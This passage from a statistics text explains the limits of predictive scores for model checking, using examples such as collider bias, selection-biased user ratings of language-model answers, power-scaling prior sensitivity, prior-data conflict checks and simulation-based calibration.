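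Their remedy is to score only the tail. They take the k largest observations, divide each by the (k + 1)th largest, and score these ratios against the distribution that the forecast's tail index implies. Unlike a fixed cut-off, this threshold rises as the sample grows. The analyst has to choose k, and a ranking that changes with small changes in k deserves little trust. Scoring the limiting tail also ignores any difference between two forecasts with the same tail index, including differences at the claim sizes an insurer usually sees.

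### Conditions and quantities outside the test

Scores on single outcomes miss differences between joint forecasts, as the forecasts of the fifth measurement showed. *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which two people forecast the tosses of a coin. One thinks each toss lands heads with probability 2/3, independently of the others. The other thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both give the first toss a 1/3 chance of tails, but the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1/3.

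The total uncertainty about one toss, measured by entropy, is 0.64 nats for both forecasters. Machine-learning researchers often divide this total into randomness in the outcome and ignorance of the parameters. It is all randomness for the first forecaster and all ignorance for the second, so a score on single tosses can't check the division. The paper *Position* (2026) adds that the usual division assumes the model can represent the true process. The problem also occurs in practice. In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) found that some popular Bayesian neural networks forecast single outcomes accurately but joint outcomes poorly, and that the quality of the joint forecasts drove performance in decision tasks.

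A model that forecasts better can also estimate a causal effect worse. Suppose x and y are independent, each N(0, 1), and a third variable z is their sum plus N(0, 1) noise, which makes z a collider, or common effect, of x and y. A regression of y on x correctly finds no effect. Adding z to the regression halves the variance of the forecast errors and improves the log score by 0.35 nats per observation, but the coefficient of x becomes −0.5. Someone who read that coefficient as a causal effect would expect raising x to lower y.

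Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation*, investigated when a better score goes with a better estimate of an effect. They simulated 28,800 data sets of 100 observations and fitted 60 regressions to each. They compared only models that had the same predictors but differed in the shape of the likelihood and the function linking the predictors to the outcome. If the predictors allowed an unbiased estimate, a higher elpd usually went with a smaller error in the estimated effect. Depending on the scenario, this held in 95 to 99 per cent of data sets for outcomes with only a lower bound, and in 63 to 94 per cent for outcomes bounded on both sides.

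When the model left out a common cause of x and y, or included a collider, better forecasts often went with more false findings of an effect. Scholz and Bürkner's results support using scores to choose a likelihood once the causal structure is settled. They provide little evidence about choosing a prior, because the study used flat priors throughout.

### A study where the score and the target disagree

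In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) wanted to estimate how often a language model gives satisfactory answers when only some users leave a rating. They took 10,232 answers on 18 topics and simulated ratings from users who were more likely to rate an answer when dissatisfied. According to scores from GPT-4, 62.5 per cent of the answers were good.

The data for each topic are two counts, the number of ratings and the number of positive ratings. The model has three unknowns, the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users, so different combinations of values fit equally well. If 60 per cent of answers are good, 5 per cent of satisfied users respond and 15 per cent of dissatisfied users respond, then 9 per cent of answers get a rating and a third of the ratings are positive. The expected counts are the same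 if only a third of answers are good and 9 per cent of each group respond.

| Assumption about response rates | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval | LOO elpd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally | 36.4% | 33.1 to 39.5% | −134.66 |
| Rates differ, but are the same for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2 to 86.0% | −220.91 |
| Rates differ by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0 to 52.7% | −135.05 |
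| Rates differ by topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6 to 72.0% | −133.59 |

The first model's estimate was off by 26 percentage points, but its LOO score was only 1.07 nats behind the best model's, a difference within its standard error. Morandi and Viswanathan report that the first model sometimes has the best LOO score. It also scored 86 nats better than the second model, although the second model's estimate was slightly closer to the truth. In 50 repetitions of the simulation, the first model's 95 per cent interval never contained the true value, while the last model's always did.

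The last model succeeded because of its priors, which put the response rate of satisfied users at about 7 per cent and that of dissatisfied users at about 2.5 times as much. These priors suited the test, in which the simulated response rate of satisfied users also averaged 7 per cent. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded at the same rate, this model's estimate was off by 12.5 points and the first model's by 0.8. Morandi and Viswanathan conclude that LOO will on average choose the wrong model in such problems. That goes further than their evidence, since LOO ranked the model with the best estimate first in their main comparison. The algebra implies that the models' scores are nearly equal, so LOO can't reliably choose between them.

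### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Power-scaling measures how much a posterior depends on the prior and on the likelihood. In *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) raise the prior to a power α close to 1 and see how the posterior changes, then do the same with the likelihood. A power above 1 strengthens the part being scaled, and a power below 1 weakens it. Raising the likelihood to a power of 2 is like observing every data point twice.

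The analyst can test how sensitive the posterior is to the prior or the likelihood by raising either one to a power α, without refitting the model. Each posterior draw θ is weighted by the component being scaled, either the prior density p(θ) or the likelihood, raised to the power α − 1. Pareto smoothing stabilises the weights. Kallioinen and colleagues measure the change in the posterior's cumulative distribution and treat a sensitivity of 0.05 or more as a warning. For a normal posterior, a sensitivity of 0.05 corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.3 standard deviations when the power doubles.

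In the running example, squaring the N(0, 1) prior turns it into N(0, 0.5). When the four measurements average 0.8, this moves the posterior mean from 0.64 to 0.53, about a quarter of a standard deviation. When they average 5, it moves the mean from 4 to 3.33, or 1.5 standard deviations. Squaring the likelihood instead moves the mean from 4 to 4.44. Strong sensitivity to both parts suggests that the prior and the data conflict. Sensitivity to the prior with little sensitivity to the likelihood suggests that the data carry little information about the parameter. The difference a − b is the extreme case, because squaring its prior halves its variance and squaring the likelihood has no effect.

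Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a regression that predicts body fat from 13 body measurements. They gave every coefficient an N(0, 1) prior, which looked harmless. But wrist size varies much less than waist size, so its coefficient has to be larger in magnitude, and the prior pulled it towards zero. The wrist coefficient had a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. After they matched the priors to the scale of each measurement, the coefficient changed from −1.45 to −1.86 and its sensitivity to the prior fell to 0.00.

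They also describe a researcher who expects an event in about 1 of 1,000 cases and then sees none in 100. These data can't correct the prior. A Beta(1, 999) prior and a Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior both have a mean of 0.001, but after the 100 cases their posterior means are 0.0009 and 0.0005.

Sensitivity isn't evidence of an error, however. For the hospital whose only patient had a result of 3, squaring the prior moves the estimate by 0.71 posterior standard deviations in the correct model and 0.73 in the model with two cancelling faults. Power-scaling also has no effect on flat priors and tests only small changes of one kind. In a study of a treatment for ear infections, an unreasonable prior on one parameter changed the estimates of others, but the diagnostic gave a warning only for that parameter. Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors until the warnings stop, because a prior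 based on real knowledge may justifiably conflict with a small data set.

### Does the prior conflict with the data?

*Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) defines prior-data conflict as the case where the prior puts all its probability in the tails of the likelihood. Michael Evans and Hadas Moshonov proposed a check in 2006 that distinguishes this fault from a bad likelihood. The analyst tests the likelihood first and tests the prior only if the likelihood passes, as *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) explains.

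The second test, like Box's, is a prior predictive check. It checks a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that contains all the information in the data about the parameters under the likelihood. The p-value is the probability of a summary whose density is no higher than the observed one's. For a normal mean with known variance, the summary is the sample average, so an average of 5 in the running example gives the same p-value as Box's check, 8 in a million.

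*Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) instead measures the divergence between the posterior and the prior, and compares it with the divergences for data sets simulated from the model. In the running example, the posterior variance is always 0.2, so the divergence depends only on how far the sample average is from zero, and the result is again 8 in a million. The two checks can give different results in models with several parameters.

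The order of the tests helps in the hospital example. If each hospital has two patients, the difference between their results doesn't depend on the hospital's average or the prior on that average. Under the model with two faults, these differences have a variance of 1, but their real variance is 2. With 50 hospitals, the sum of squared differences would typically be about five standard deviations above the value expected under the model. With one patient per hospital, this test is impossible, and the model passes the test of the prior.

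Vague priors almost always pass this check, as they do Box's. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) shows that a uniform prior on the probabilities of several categories gives a tail probability of exactly 1, whatever the data. A vague prior can still bias an analysis, so *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) treats prior-data conflict and bias as separate questions. The check also cannot test the prior on a − b, because the sufficient statistic depends only on a + b.

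### Recovering known parameters

In simulated data, the analyst knows the true parameters and can check whether the model finds them. Simulation-based calibration checking does this systematically. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) sets out an algorithm along these lines:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the likelihood at that value.
3. Fit the model and find the posterior probability of a value below the true one.
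4. Repeat many times and check that these probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1.

*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) notes that the probabilities should be uniform for any quantity calculated from the parameters, so the analyst can test the quantity of interest, such as a treatment effect. A U-shaped histogram of these probabilities suggests that the posteriors are too narrow, just as a U-shaped PIT histogram suggests that the forecasts are too narrow.

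Earlier versions of simulation-based calibration would pass faulty software that ignored the data and returned the prior as the posterior, because the true value and the posterior draws would come from the same distribution. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) fix this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* by also testing quantities that depend on the data, especially the likelihood of the whole data set. The true parameter usually gives the simulated data a higher likelihood than a random draw from the prior does, so the faulty software would fail.

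The check tests the computation and not the model's assumptions, because the simulated data come from the model itself, so the model with two cancelling faults would pass. To see the effect of a wrong assumption, the analyst has to simulate from one model and fit another. If the hospital data come from the correct model and the analyst fits the faulty one, the 90 per cent posterior intervals for a hospital's average contain the true value only 80 per cent of the time, even though the forecasts for first patients are perfect.

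Morandi and Viswanathan recommend this kind of simulation test for choosing between models when the target is unobservable. Scholz and Bürkner point out that the test's value depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real process. An analyst who doesn't consider that dissatisfied users respond more often will leave this out of both the model and the simulation, and the wrong model will recover the simulated truth every time.

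### Measuring what the data leave out

A different kind of data may separate two models that the existing data can't. An analyst learns more about a − b from one direct measurement of a than from a million measurements of a + b. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest checking a small set of the language model's answers by hand. A random sample of 100 would estimate the share of good answers with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to reject a model that is wrong by 26 points.

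To find out whether X causes Y, a researcher can set X at random and record Y. Larger changes in X usually give stronger evidence. In the earlier example, if X causes Y, each outcome favours the correct model by 2.35 nats on average when the researcher sets X to 3, but by only 0.10 nats when X is 0.1. Experiments also test a model only under the conditions they include. If Y stops rising once X passes 3, trials with X between 0 and 3 will support a straight line, but the line's forecast for X = 10 will be wrong.
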